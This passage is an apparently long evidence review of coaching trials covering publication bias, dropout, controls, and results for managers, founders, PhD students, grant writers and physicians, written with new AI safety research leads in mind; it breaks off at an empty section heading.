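Researchers use a funnel plot to look for missing trials. Each trial is a point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, and the most precise trials are at the top. Precise trials should lie close to the average and imprecise ones should scatter widely on both sides of it, forming an upside-down funnel. When small trials with poor results are missing, there is a gap at the bottom left.

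De Haan and Nilsson's plot has such a gap, and a statistical test confirmed that the less precise trials had larger effects (p < 0.001). The median effect is also larger in small samples, at about 0.75 in the ten smallest and about 0.34 in the ten largest.

To estimate how much this matters, they used a method called trim-and-fill. It removes the most extreme trials from the right side of the plot until the rest are roughly symmetrical, and takes the centre of those as the corrected average. It then restores the removed trials and adds a mirror image of each on the left, to stand for unpublished trials. Here it added 16 trials, and the average fell from 0.59 to 0.32 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.52). Nicolau and colleagues used the same method, which added 29 effect sizes and lowered their average from 0.43 to 0.27, although they concluded that there was no publication bias.

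The 0.32 is probably not the true effect either. Trim-and-fill assumes the plot is lopsided because trials are missing, but small trials can have larger effects for other reasons. They may have had better coaches, or measured progress on goals, where effects are large anyway. When true effects vary a lot between trials, the method can add trials even if none are missing.

Some of the added trials are also implausible. The mirror image of the nurses' trial would have an effect of about −1.8, meaning that coaching made nurses much worse at life support. With such trials included, the prediction interval runs from −0.99 to 1.63.

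The odd standard errors used to weight the trials may also distort the estimate of bias. A trial with 30 managers has a standard error of 0.09 and a small effect (0.15), while one with 161 managers has a standard error of 0.26 and a large effect (0.86). If small effects tend to come with small standard errors regardless of trial size, the plot will be lopsided even if every trial has been published. There is probably some real bias, because the difference in effect between the largest and smallest samples does not depend on the standard errors, but the correction from 0.59 to 0.32 may be too large.

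### Coaching compared with what?

People in a coaching trial know whether they have a coach, whereas patients in a drug trial take identical pills and don't know which treatment they are getting. People who are coached expect to improve, and that alone may make them feel better, or at least say they do. People on a waiting list know they are missing out. They may even put off working on a problem because they expect help later, which would make the coached group look better by comparison.

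The solution is an active control, in which the comparison group gets something that takes similar time and attention. To test ways of reducing procrastination, Losch and colleagues (2016) assigned 84 psychology students to individual coaching, coaching exercises done alone, group training or no help. Individual coaching and group training both reduced procrastination. The students with a coach made the most progress on their goals, while those who did the exercises alone did not make good progress. This suggests that a coach adds something to the exercises, but also that training can provide some of the same benefit. De Haan and Nilsson's effect of 0.90 for this trial compares coaching with no help, so their average does not reflect how well the training worked.

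The chatbot group in the trial by de Haan and colleagues is also a kind of active control, because its leaders also set goals and answered structured questions about them. The human-coached leaders' advantage in goal progress is about a third smaller against the chatbot group than against the waiting list, so some of the benefit may come from setting a goal and returning to it regularly. This is a weak test, though, because 12 of the 37 people in the chatbot group made little or no use of the chatbot, and the difference between the chatbot group and the waiting list was not statistically significant.

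De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barger (2025) that tested the role of expectations. All the coached students had one session with a human coach, but some met the coach as an avatar with a distorted voice and believed it was an AI. This belief made no difference to how effective the coaching was. That makes it somewhat less likely that expectations explain the benefit, but it doesn't show what an hour with any friendly, attentive person would have achieved.

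How much this matters depends on what an organisation would do instead of coaching. One that would do nothing for its new leads can reasonably use the benefit measured against a waiting list. If it would pay for a management course or a peer group, that figure overstates what it would gain by choosing coaching.

### People who drop out

Coachees who find the sessions useless may stop coming and ignore the final questionnaire, leaving only the satisfied ones to be measured. According to de Haan and colleagues, the trials in de Haan and Nilsson's review lost 14% of participants on average, and one lost 55%. Twelve trials reported no losses, but de Haan and colleagues think these trials replaced people who left or recruited people who could not easily leave, such as students and employees.

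Suppose that the coached leads who finish a trial improve by 0.4 points and the control group by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The apparent effect is 0.40 standard deviations. Suppose also that coaching did nothing for the leads who dropped out, so they improved by 0.2. The true effect is then 0.34 if 14% of the coached leads dropped out, which is a modest bias, and 0.18 if 55% did. Dropout can therefore greatly inflate the result of a single trial, but it probably accounts for little of the average effect across trials, unless coaching harmed many of those who left.

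De Haan and colleagues tried to test whether dropout distorts the results of coaching trials. They sent reminders by email, text and phone until every coachee had completed every questionnaire, including those who had given up on the coaching. They then repeated the analysis without the 15 people who had not taken part as planned. The effects on the two goals rose only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.70 and from 0.75 to 0.83, which they took as a first sign that dropout does not distort results. However, 12 of the 15 were in the chatbot group and two were on the waiting list. Only one person had dropped out of human coaching, so the test could hardly have detected bias from dropout in that group.

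They also argue that leaving may be a sensible decision for someone who already has what she wanted. This is surely true of some people, but researchers can find out how many only if they keep measuring those who leave.

### Many outcomes, and researchers who believe in coaching

The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is to find a significant result by chance. If coaching had no effect and a trial tested nine unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 37%.

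The trial by de Haan and colleagues has a likely example of bias. The chatbot group scored significantly higher than the waiting list on self-efficacy, with an effect of 0.66. But its score had hardly changed since the start, and the difference disappeared in a regression, so the researchers considered that it might be due to chance. The human-coached group led the same waiting list by 1.60 points, almost the same as the chatbot group's 1.58. The researchers treat the human-coached group's lead as an effect of coaching and say a further analysis confirmed it, but it should arouse some suspicion too.

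Researchers can guard against this by publishing their main outcome and planned analysis before they begin, which De Haan and colleagues acknowledge they did not do.

Many coaching researchers also coach, train coaches or have built a career on the subject. Even honest researchers may choose the outcomes on which coaching does best, or run the programme with unusual care. Anthony Grant, who founded the University of Sydney's coaching psychology unit, was an author of the trials that supplied eight of the 39 samples in de Haan and Nilsson's pool. Those eight effects range from 0.69 to 1.67, all above the overall average. With the published weights, they average about 1.17, and the other 31 samples average about 0.50. Grover and Furnham noted that all three studies of resilience in their review had positive results and had Grant as an author.

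About 0.1 of the headline 0.59 depends on the work of one researcher, Grant, but this doesn't prove bias. His trials often measured progress on goals as the coachees saw it, which produces large effects in other people's trials too. He may also have been good at running coaching programmes.

De Haan works at a business school's centre for coaching, and two of his own trials are in the pool, with effects of 0.77 and 0.86. The title of the second calls it "near-randomized", although the meta-analysis was meant to include only randomised trials. In the 2026 trial, most of the coachees were his remote colleagues, and several thanked him personally for arranging the coaching, so they may well have answered his questionnaires generously. One of that trial's researchers, Terblanche, had a commercial interest in the chatbot it tested, but the chatbot didn't beat the waiting list on goals.

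### The effect that colleagues would notice

These biases overlap, so subtracting each from 0.59 would remove some of the same exaggeration twice. It is better to start with the 0.29 that de Haan and Nilsson found when colleagues or assessors did the judging.

If publication bias inflated this figure as much as trim-and-fill suggests for the whole pool, the true value would be about 0.16. That correction is probably too large, because these eight samples differ no more than would be expected by chance, and many of the small trials with very large effects relied on self-reports. Noise in the ratings may also hide some real improvement. A reasonable range for the average effect is therefore 0.15 to 0.35, with a best guess of about 0.25, close to the 0.24 that Wang and colleagues found for performance rated by others.

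If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.5, an effect size of 0.25 is an eighth of a point. A randomly chosen coached lead would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen uncoached one about 57% of the time. This is a real benefit if it lasts, but few teams would notice it in their own lead. The trials behind this estimate also include experts' ratings of oncologists' consultations, so the figure for managers alone could differ.

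## Does coaching make managers better at leading teams?

Most people in coaching trials did not manage anyone, so the overall averages are weak evidence of whether coaching makes someone a better manager. De Haan and Nilsson also calculated an average for leaders alone, which was 0.54 (seven samples, 343 people), with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.09.

### Why the average for leaders settles little

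The interval includes zero, so by that measure the result narrowly misses ordinary statistical significance, although the p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The result clearly misses the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that de Haan and Nilsson also applied. They had tested four groups of coachees, so they divided 0.05 by four (a Bonferroni correction).

The interval for leaders includes a very large average benefit and almost no average harm, so these results don't show that coaching fails with them. The estimate for students is nearly the same, at 0.56, and is significant mainly because there were more student samples and their results varied less. De Haan and Nilsson had predicted that leaders would benefit less, because a coach has less influence over someone senior inside an organisation. The gap of 0.02 between leaders and students hardly supports this, although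 they write that their results do.

The average doesn't establish that coaching works with leaders either. The individual effects range from 0.07 to 1.60, and the prediction interval for a new programme is roughly −0.7 to 1.8, which includes zero. The largest effect is Grant and colleagues' result for senior managers' progress on goals. Without it, the average would fall to between 0.35 and 0.4.

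The figure also seems to contain a mistake. The published measure of how much the effects vary fits six samples, not seven. Pooling six of the leadership trials, without the two samples of middle managers from Williams and Lowman's trial, reproduces the average and its interval almost exactly. Adding those two samples leaves the average at about 0.55 but narrows the interval to about 0.2 to 0.9, well above zero.

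So whether coaching "significantly" helps leaders depends on a decision about two samples. Managers in both samples rated their own leadership, and self-ratings tend to show larger effects than colleagues' ratings. Trials in which other people rated the managers are more useful for judging whether a team is better led.

### Trials that asked other people

*Using coaching to enhance the effects of behavioral feedback to managers* (Kochanowski and Yukl, 2010) tested coaching with 30 managers in American food retailing, 15 of whom worked with an executive coach in addition to receiving feedback on their behaviour. Before and after, subordinates rated how the managers influenced people, for instance by giving reasons or consulting them. The effect was 0.15. Its standard error is one of the oddly small ones in de Haan and Nilsson's analysis. A confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.9 would be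 normal for 30 people, so the trial is weak evidence on its own.

The trial with the most detail about what coaches did is *Changing principals' leadership through feedback and coaching* (Goff, Guthrie and colleagues, 2014). The researchers randomised 52 heads of elementary and middle schools. All of them received feedback from their teachers, and 26 also had a coach. The researchers collected measures of leadership from the heads and their teachers in autumn, winter and spring.

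In a brief with the same title, Goff, Goldring and colleagues (2015) say the coaches helped by going through the teachers' feedback with each head, dealing with the head's resistance to it, and working out which problems to tackle first. The researchers suggest that eight to ten sessions, about one a month, may be enough to change behaviour.

They found a positive effect on heads' leadership development, but no noticeable effect on how much heads helped individual teachers to improve. They attribute the second result to heads' tendency to respond to the feedback in staff meetings, which are easier to arrange than separate conversations with each teacher. A research lead whose team tells her that she rarely comments on their work could easily do the same, announcing a new policy at the weekly meeting but leaving her one-to-ones unchanged.

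De Haan and Nilsson estimate this trial's effect at 0.27, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.68, so it isn't statistically significant in their analysis. Goff and colleagues used instrumental variables, a method that can use random assignment to estimate the effect of coaching on the people who actually took it up. When some people skip their sessions, this gives a larger figure than comparing the two groups as assigned. Goff and colleagues call their findings a lower bound because behaviour may take more than a year to change. That may be right, but gains can also fade after coaching ends, and they measured leadership only during the year of the study.

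The two groups may also have differed in how much feedback they had received. The Institute of Education Sciences, a US government agency, funded the project, and its *Improving Principal Leadership Through Feedback and Coaching* describes a plan to coach heads who had already received a year of feedback. The comparison group would only just have started to receive it. The published article describes a single year with 52 heads rather than the planned 60, so the design may have changed. If it didn't, some of the measured effect comes from the extra year of feedback.

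Finn, Mason and Bradley (2007), in *Doing Well with Executive Coaching*, studied senior managers on a year-long leadership programme that included coaching. They compared 11 managers who had an executive coach with 12 who did not. They measured transformational leadership, which roughly means inspiring people to work towards a shared vision, using 360-degree feedback and questionnaires the managers completed. The effect was 0.43, with an interval from −0.43 to 1.29. De Haan and Nilsson had no scores from before the coaching for this trial, so they could not check whether the coached managers were better to begin with. With 11 people in a group, two or three unusually good leaders could produce a difference of this size.

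The largest of these trials, published by De Haan, Gray and Bonneywell in 2019, had 161 managers, all women, in a healthcare company. According to Coaching at Work's *Active Ingredients*, the company had about 100,000 employees in more than 120 countries, and the managers came from two consecutive groups on a leadership programme based entirely on coaching. The 89 coached managers worked with experienced executive coaches, partly in groups. The effect was 0.86, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37.

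This is the most impressive result for managers at work, but the figure of 0.86 almost certainly comes from the managers themselves rather than their colleagues. The researchers collected 360-degree feedback on the coaching relationship and the effectiveness of the coaching. However, the effects in de Haan and Nilsson's pool of colleagues' and assessors' ratings vary too little for the pool to include an effect that large from a trial this precise.

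| Trial | Managers | Coaching compared with | Who judged | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kochanowski and Yukl | 30 in food retailing | Feedback alone | Subordinates | 0.15 |
| Goff and colleagues | 52 heads of schools | Feedback alone | Teachers and the heads themselves | 0.27 |
| Finn and colleagues | 23 senior managers | No coaching | Colleagues and the managers themselves | 0.43 |
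| De Haan, Gray and Bonneywell | 161 women in healthcare | No coaching | Probably the managers themselves | 0.86 |

The average effect in the first three trials, weighted by number of participants, is 0.27, close to the best guess of 0.25 for colleagues' ratings in general. The trials included only 105 managers in total, so the confidence interval is wide, at about −0.1 to 0.65. In the first two, the comparison groups also received feedback, which makes for a harder test of coaching than a comparison with a waiting list. An organisation that already runs 360-degree reviews should expect something like these smaller effects from adding a coach.

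A fourth trial, Deviney (1994), points to a smaller effect. Higher-ranking managers coached middle managers, and the trial compared 360-degree ratings before and after. De Haan and Nilsson put the effect at 0.07. The coach was also the coachee's manager or instructor, so the result is better evidence about bosses who coach than about independent coaches.

Studies like these are too small to detect a realistic benefit. A trial that simply compares final ratings needs about 250 managers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25. Cerni, Curtis and Colmar's *Executive coaching can enhance transformational leadership* included 14 secondary school heads in total. If they were split evenly, only an effect above about 1.2 would have been significant.

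Newer trials are larger, but none from 2024 to 2026 appears to have compared how teams rated coached and uncoached managers. *Can I improve my personal goal level through executive coaching over time?* describes a trial that randomly assigned 202 managers from 13 organisations to coaching or a waiting list. The outcome was the managers' own view of their goals. The published comparison in the 2026 trial of human and AI coaches also used only self-ratings.

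### New managers at a retailer

Most managers in the trials above had some experience of the job. Egan and Song (2005) studied new managers at a multinational retailer and presented the results at a psychology conference. According to de Haan and Nilsson's summary, 54 new managers had external executive coaches and 49 did not. The coached managers received higher ratings from their line managers, with an effect size of 0.6. The two groups also differed significantly in self-reported job satisfaction and commitment to the organisation.

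An effect of 0.6 would mean that a randomly chosen coached manager was rated better than a randomly chosen uncoached one about 66% of the time. With groups of this size, the confidence interval would be about 0.2 to 1.0, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect. The study also avoids the most obvious problem with self-reports, and its participants were at the same stage as a researcher who has just been given a team.

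Organisational pressure and drop-outs undid the randomisation in this trial and one other. Egan and Song called it a quasi-experiment in the paper's title, and de Haan and Nilsson left it out of their average.

A little interference in who gets coached could produce a sizeable effect. Suppose the company moved ten promising managers from the control group into the coached group and ten ordinary ones the other way, and that the promising ones would have been rated one standard deviation higher in any case. The coached group's average would rise by about 0.19 standard deviations and the control group's would fall by about 0.20. Even if the coaching did nothing, the groups would differ by 0.39, nearly two thirds of the effect that Egan and Song found. Comparing each manager's rating with an earlier one would remove much of this bias, but new managers may have no earlier rating as managers.

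Drop-outs could add to the problem if struggling new managers left the coached group. The line managers probably also knew who had a coach. Some may have requested the coaching, which would give them a reason to see improvement.

The study still deserves some weight. New managers plausibly gain more from a coach than experienced ones, because they have more to learn and fewer habits to undo, and the study's result fits that idea. But its estimate of 0.6 is probably too high, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with randomisation that held.

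### Twenty-four charity directors

Much of the enthusiasm for coaching new leaders comes from programmes with no control group. CompassPoint's *Executive Coaching Project* (2003), for example, gave 24 fairly new directors of charities in the San Francisco Bay Area 40 hours of coaching each over about a year. The directors could give up to ten of those hours to senior staff and board members, and they also met one another at three round tables. An outside research firm surveyed them at the start, after six months and at the end.

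The directors rated their satisfaction at 4.6 out of five on average. They reported significant improvements in their leadership, communication with staff, clarity of vision and work-life balance. One credited the coaching with helping the organisation make payroll. The evaluation concluded that coaching "appears to have had a profound impact" on the directors and their organisations.

That conclusion is too strong. Ten of the 24 directors had been in the job for a year or less when coaching began, and people normally get better at running an organisation in their first years. Many of the ratings improved more in the first six months than in the second. This could be because coaching worked quickly, or because new directors learned most of the job early on.

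For five case studies, the evaluators planned to interview a staff or board member as well as the director. The directors chose these interviewees, and some offered nobody because they didn't think anyone could comment on their progress. If the people around a director can't tell whether she has improved, her own report of better communication with them deserves some caution.

The directors' job stress did not change significantly, and their relations with their boards improved little. Ryan writes that the project was partly a test of whether coaching could keep talented people in the sector, but by the end the directors planned to stay in their jobs no longer than they had planned at the start. In interviews, some said that coaching had persuaded them to stay longer, while others had begun to question whether they wanted the job.

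These results suggest that the directors didn't simply answer every question more favourably out of gratitude. They don't prove that coaching has no effect on stress or retention, because 23 completed surveys are too few to detect a modest change. The economy was also weak that year, and without a control group we can't know whether stress would otherwise have risen. Leaving may also be the right choice for a director who discovers that she doesn't want to run an organisation, though her funder may disagree.

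Ryan asked five other charity directors about recent successes and struggles without mentioning coaching, because people tend to praise a programme they enjoyed. Coaching came up much more often in the success stories, which he took as a possible sign that it worked. But people may be more likely to remember a coach's help when things turned out well.

### The team's work and who stays

The randomised trials of managers in de Haan and Nilsson's pool used ratings and questionnaires as outcomes. None measured what the manager's team produced or how many of its members left. The evidence that coaching improves team output or retention is therefore indirect, and depends on the assumption that managers whose colleagues rate them slightly higher also have teams that do better work and stay together longer.

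The school project came closest to testing this. According to IES, the researchers planned to measure heads' leadership and pupils' achievement, which is roughly a school's equivalent of output. Neither the article's abstract nor the later brief reports a result for achievement.

Another trial, in 127 American schools, shows that such a test is possible. It gave teachers and heads regular feedback on their performance for two years, which improved classroom practice, heads' leadership and pupils' mathematics scores, but not their reading scores. Wayne, in *What Happens When Educators Get More Feedback?*, points out that staff received three types of feedback and the trial can't show which mattered. Staff may also have improved simply because someone was watching them. The trial tested feedback, not coaching, but its results cast doubt on Goff and colleagues' view that feedback alone is unlikely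 to change how heads behave.

Outside schools, *Executive Coaching as a Transfer of Training Tool* describes an early attempt to measure productivity, in which 31 managers at a municipal agency took a conventional management course and then had eight weeks of individual coaching. Productivity rose by 22.4% after the course, before the coaching started. Since the same managers received both, any later gain could be due to the coaching, a delayed effect of the course, or more practice at whatever was being measured.

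Retention would be easier to count than research output, but detecting an effect on it would require a large trial. Suppose 15% of team members normally leave each year and coaching their lead would reduce this to 10%. A trial would need about 680 team members in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With seven people per team, that is about 100 coached leads and 100 uncoached ones, and more if people from the same team tend to leave together.

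## What do trials with founders, scientists and physicians show?

Founders, scientists and physicians do expert work with a lot of freedom in how they do it, so they resemble AI safety founders and researchers more than most corporate managers do. Some trials with founders and scientists measured results that coachees can't easily exaggerate, such as whether a firm survived or a researcher won a grant, but the "coaches" in those trials mostly gave expert advice. Physicians received something closer to coaching in the strict sense, but their trials mainly measured how they felt.

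### Technology founders in Germany

*The effect of business coaching on NTBF survival* (Ungerer, Heinzelmann and colleagues, 2019) compared 36 founders of new technology-based firms (NTBFs) who received state-sponsored coaching with 57 who did not. The coached founders did no better on any indicator of survival capability, a score for how well placed a young firm is to survive.

The researchers had planned a much larger trial. HTWG Konstanz's project page, *covent rct*, describes a plan to recruit 450 firms over three years and coach 150 of them. That trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations. With groups of 36 and 57 founders, the effect would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. If the true effect of coaching was 0.25, the smaller trial had about a one in five chance of detecting it.

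In an account for the Innovation Growth Lab, which funded the trial, the team explained what went wrong. Too few firms came to the training events where the researchers recruited. Only 30% of firms answered the follow-up questionnaire at first, and phone calls, a prize draw and a free "venture health check" raised this to 57%. Until the money ran out, any firm could get the coaching by asking, and 64 firms from outside the sample did. Halfway through, the researchers found that far more firms than expected had dropped out or not kept to their assigned group. In 2018 the state cancelled the coaching budget, which ended the experiment.

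A trial can miss a real benefit when firms don't keep to their assigned groups. If 60% of the firms assigned to coaching took it up and 20% of the control firms got coaching anyway, a true effect of 0.3 would produce a difference of only 0.12 between the groups.

The firms that had received coaching did better than the group assigned to it. The team suggests that either the coaching worked or founders with better prospects were more likely to ask for it. The data can't show which, so the trial is very weak evidence for or against coaching.

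The trial also tested a mixture of methods. The coaches passed on "tactical knowledge", and Innovation Growth Lab's *how effective is business coaching as a support intervention* describes business coaching as a combination of teaching, training, mentoring and consulting. Much of that falls outside de Haan and Nilsson's definition of coaching, so even a perfect version of this trial would have provided little evidence about a coach who mainly asks questions.

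### Advice between founders in India

An experiment with Indian founders had much better results, and it explicitly tested advice. In *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues randomly paired 100 founders of growing software firms at a three-day retreat. For two days, the partners advised each other on managing people, finding opportunities for growth and staying ahead of competitors. Each founder left with a checklist of changes to make.

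Before the retreat, the founders had reported how often, from never to daily, they set shared goals, measured performance, gave direct feedback and made expectations clear. Chatterji and colleagues combined the answers into a score for how actively each founder managed people. They had paired the founders at random, so only chance determined whether a founder got advice from an active manager or a passive one.

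Two years later, 74 of the 100 firms were still operating. A partner who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between doing these things monthly and weekly, raised a firm's chance of survival from 75% to 85%. Such a partner also left the firm with 28% more employees, or about 2.5 people for a typical firm of nine. Research assistants collected the two-year results from websites and LinkedIn profiles without knowing who had advised whom, so the founders' opinions of the retreat could not affect the results.

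These are large effects for two days of conversation, but they are uncertain. The plausible range for the 28% estimate is from under 10% to over 50%. The analysis also counts a closed firm as having no employees, so perhaps half of the growth effect comes from more firms staying open.

Every founder in the experiment got advice, so the results don't show whether advice is better than none. The other 73 founders at the retreat worked with the organisers' own coaches and would have made a useful comparison if the researchers had assigned them at random. Firms whose founders had a passive partner shrank to about four people on average, which suggests poor advice can harm firms, although some of them would presumably have closed anyway.

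The 23 founders with an MBA hardly responded to their partner's advice, good or bad. The effect on growth was about twice as large when both partners lived in the same city, possibly because they kept talking after the retreat. Only ten pairs lived in the same city, so this evidence is weak at best.

Chatterji and colleagues distinguish this informal advice from coaching. An adviser passes on what he does in his own firm, so his habits matter a great deal. If a coach only helps a founder think through her own options, it should matter much less whether the coach ever held regular one-to-ones with an employee. But coaches often do give advice, especially to new leaders, as the coaches Ryan interviewed admitted. Chatterji and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that managers are poor judges of whether their own practices are good, so founders may not recognise bad advice. A founder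 who expects advice from a coach should therefore find out how the coach has run a team, preferably from someone who was on it.

### PhD students and senior scientists

*The Academy for Future Science Faculty* (Thakore, Naffziger-Hirsch and colleagues, 2014) describes a programme of the same name that offered American PhD students in biomedicine coaching from a senior scientist at another university. The programme aimed to get more students, particularly women and those from ethnic minorities, into academic careers. It recruited 204 students at the start of their PhD and 121 near the end, and assigned about half of each cohort to coaching. Each coach had a group of ten students, which met in person for two or three days a year and kept in touch through video meetings, calls and emails.

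Williams, Thakore and McGee, in *Coaching to Augment Mentoring to Achieve Faculty Diversity* (2016), report the first year's results for the students near the end of their PhD. The students rated how achievable they found an academic career on a scale from one to ten. The coached group's rating rose from 5.75 to 6.39, while the control group's fell from 6.58 to 5.81. The effect size calculated from these changes is about 0.60.

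Much of that effect comes from the control group's higher starting point, since ratings that begin high tend to fall anyway. At the end of the year the groups differed by only 0.58 points, or 0.23 standard deviations, which could easily be chance with 36 students in each group. The true effect probably lies between this end-of-year difference and the effect given above.

The students also rated how desirable an academic career was. Ratings fell less among the coached students (from 7.00 to 6.36) than in the control group (from 7.83 to 5.97). Nearly all of this difference comes from 15 men in the control group, whose average rating dropped from 8.60 to 5.40. Women's ratings changed by similar amounts in both groups.

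The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 72 of the 121 students answered both surveys. The organisers filled the coaching places first, aiming for an equal mix of ethnic groups, and then ran short of minority applicants for the control group. In the analysis, 25% of the coached students were white, compared with 67% of the control group. Chance alone therefore did not decide who got a coach, although Williams and colleagues call the study a randomised trial.

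Wanting an academic job is also very different from getting one. Thakore and colleagues planned to follow the students into their careers, and researchers are still using the data. *Becoming Biomedical Faculty* (2026), for example, combines data from 23 Academy participants and 17 people from another study. But it analyses the credentials of successful candidates and doesn't test whether coaching helped anyone succeed.

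The interviews are more useful for understanding what an outside coach can add. All nine students interviewed from one group valued having a coach with no connection to their university. The coach said she felt free with them because "they are not directly linked to my work". A supervisor needs a student's results for the next paper or grant, so may find it hard to be neutral about whether the student should leave the project. AI safety researchers can have the same problem with a manager. However, Williams and colleagues chose this group because it had met most often, so other groups may have benefited less from the programme.

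### Coaching for grant applications

Grants are one of the few objective measures of success for a researcher who leads a project. The National Research Mentoring Network, funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has run several programmes that coach scientists through writing a grant application. *Grant writing coaching groups* (Okuyemi, Weber-Main and colleagues, 2026) tested variations of this approach with 367 early-career researchers from 168 institutions.

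Everyone in the trial joined a group of four or five researchers and also had a scientific adviser in their own field. Each group met by video eight times over five months. Members commented on each other's drafts, as did the coach, an established scientist with NIH funding. Some groups also held a mock review panel.

The researchers then randomised the groups on two additions. One was up to ten more hours of individual coaching over the following 18 months. The other was a formal role for the participant's scientific adviser, which meant reviewing an early draft for the coach, attending a group session, and meeting the coach and the participant together.

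Involving the adviser seems to have helped faculty members. Of those whose adviser had a formal role, 42% won a national grant within 30 months, compared with 28% of the others. Of those given extra hours, 41% won one, compared with 29% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for initial differences between the groups. Neither addition made a clear difference for postdoctoral researchers.

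When faculty and postdoctoral researchers were combined, the benefit of involving the adviser was not significant after the same adjustment (p = 0.13). The analysis also treated all participants as independent, using an ordinary regression according to the published methods, although members of a group shared a coach. One excellent coach could have helped several people win grants, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than reported.

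None of this shows whether the coaching worked, because every participant had some. Okuyemi and colleagues thought it would be unethical to leave anyone without coaching, given the evidence that it helped. *Grant application outcomes for biomedical researchers* (Weber-Main, McGee and colleagues, 2020) is part of that evidence. It tracked applications by people who had taken part in the network's earlier programmes, but it can't show how many grants they would have won without those programmes.

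Okuyemi and colleagues instead compare their participants with national figures. Among faculty members who applied for the NIH's main research grant or a similar one, 43% won at least one, compared with a success rate of 17.6% for first-time investigators nationally. But the NIH normally calculates success rates per application, not per person. Someone who submits three applications, each with a 17.6% chance, has a 44% chance of winning at least one grant. The trial also accepted only people who already had preliminary data and enough time to write. Coaching may have helped them, but this comparison is not good evidence that it did.

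These coaches gave a lot of technical help. *Exploring grant writing coaching and its role in professional development* (2025) notes that the roles of grant writing coaches are unclear, and examines how they give both technical and social support. In *Rigorous evaluation needed to advance coaching in the biomedical workforce*, Kowalczyk, Temprano and colleagues (2026) distinguish coaches from mentors and from advisers, who give direction as experts. By that definition, the network's grant coaches were largely advisers, and the Academy's senior scientists were partly mentors.

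This matters when choosing help for a new research lead. If she has never written a grant proposal or hired anyone, she needs someone who has, because she would learn more slowly from a coach's questions. If she knows she should tell a colleague his project is failing but keeps putting it off, a coach might help, while more expertise won't help much. Many new leads will have both problems. The design that worked best for faculty members in the grant trial suggests that the coach and the expert should talk at least once with the lead present.

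### Physicians and burnout

Most of the physician trials measured burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a 22-item questionnaire. It has separate scores for emotional exhaustion, from 0 to 54, depersonalisation (becoming cold or detached towards people), from 0 to 30, and a sense of personal accomplishment, from 0 to 48. Researchers often count people as burnt out if they score at least 27 for exhaustion or at least 10 for depersonalisation.

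Dyrbye and colleagues (2019) and McGonagle and colleagues (2020) tested individual sessions with professional coaches. *Impact of coaching on physician wellness* summarises the Dyrbye trial. *Physician Coaching by Professionally Trained Peers for Burnout and Well-Being* (2024) describes a trial in which the coaches were physicians. The largest trials tested an online group programme called Better Together. Mann, Shah and colleagues (2023) offered it to women training in a specialty (*Online Well-Being Group Coaching Program for Women Physician Trainees*), and Mann, Fainstad and colleagues (2025) offered it to medical students (*Medical students*).

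| Trial | People randomised | Coaching | Change in burnout, coached and control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dyrbye and colleagues | 88 physicians | One hour-long session, then half-hour ones, over five months | Share with symptoms: down 17.1 points, up 4.9 points |
| McGonagle and colleagues | 59 primary care physicians | Six individual sessions | Lower burnout than on the waiting list |
| *Physician Coaching by Professionally Trained Peers* | 138 physicians | 5.6 individual sessions on average | Average score: down 21.6%, up 2.5% |
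| Mann and colleagues (trainees) | 1,017 women | Four months of online group coaching | Exhaustion: down 3.8 points, up 0.3 points |
| Mann and colleagues (students) | 390 students | Four months of online group coaching | Exhaustion: down 0.9 points, down 0.8 points |

The improvement among physicians in the trial by Dyrbye and colleagues is impressive for only about three hours of coaching each, but it is less certain than reported. The published percentages fit groups of 41, in which seven fewer coached physicians and two more uncoached ones had symptoms at the end than at the start. The published confidence interval for the 22-point difference runs from 18.7 to 25.2, which is far too narrow for so few people. Even if nobody else had gained or lost symptoms, the interval would run from about 9 to 35. If a few others had changed in each direction, it would only just exclude zero.

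Physicians with peer coaches became much less detached from other people. Their exhaustion fell too, but the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.13). This may be because coaching changes how physicians relate to patients and colleagues but can't shorten their hours.

The analysis left out 15 of the 67 physicians assigned to coaching because they never had a session. If those 15 gained nothing, the average benefit of being offered a coach would be about 0.6 points instead of the reported 0.79. *Effect of Physician Peer Coaching (PPC) on Burnout in Hospital-Based Physicians* (2026) reports a pilot with 45 physicians, in which six sessions with a peer coach reduced exhaustion more than no coaching did. The paper describes coaching by trained physician peers as not evaluated before, although the 2024 trial had already tested it.

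Better Together takes far less of coaches' time per person. It consists of three or four live group calls a week, unlimited written coaching and weekly study modules. In the trainees' trial, coaches spent a total of about five hours a week on 502 people, or roughly ten minutes per person over the four months. Exhaustion fell by 4.1 points (0.38 standard deviations) more than in the control group. The programme had a larger effect (0.64) on impostor syndrome, the feeling of being a fraud despite one's achievements.

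Many people can stop counting as burnt out after a fairly modest improvement, which can make such changes look more dramatic than they are. The average trainee began with an exhaustion score of 30.6, and a drop of 3.8 points takes her to 26.8, just under the burnout cut-off of 27. The average score is therefore a better guide than the number of people who fall below the cut-off.

The bigger problem is that only 30% of the coached trainees answered the final survey, compared with 51% of the control group. If the coached trainees who didn't answer gained nothing, the average benefit across everyone offered the programme would be about 1.2 points, or 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers checked their results by estimating the missing scores from what they knew about each person at the start. This helps if, say, the most exhausted trainees were less likely to reply, but it can't correct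 for trainees who ignored the survey because they had stopped attending. Two of the researchers had also developed the programme.

The students had worse results than the trainees and a lower response rate. Only 35 of the coached students (18%) completed the final survey. Exhaustion fell by almost the same amount in both groups, although the coached students gained 3.0 points in self-compassion, on a scale from 12 to 60, and slightly more in flourishing. If missing answers were enough to make the programme appear to reduce burnout, they should have done so here. This is mild evidence that the trainees' improvement was at least partly real.

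We know little about how long the benefits last. McGonagle and colleagues found that the benefits remained six months after the coaching, and Mann and colleagues mention improvements a year after Better Together ended. But people on the waiting list have usually had the coaching by then, so these later results tend to be before-and-after comparisons.

### How much carries over to research teams

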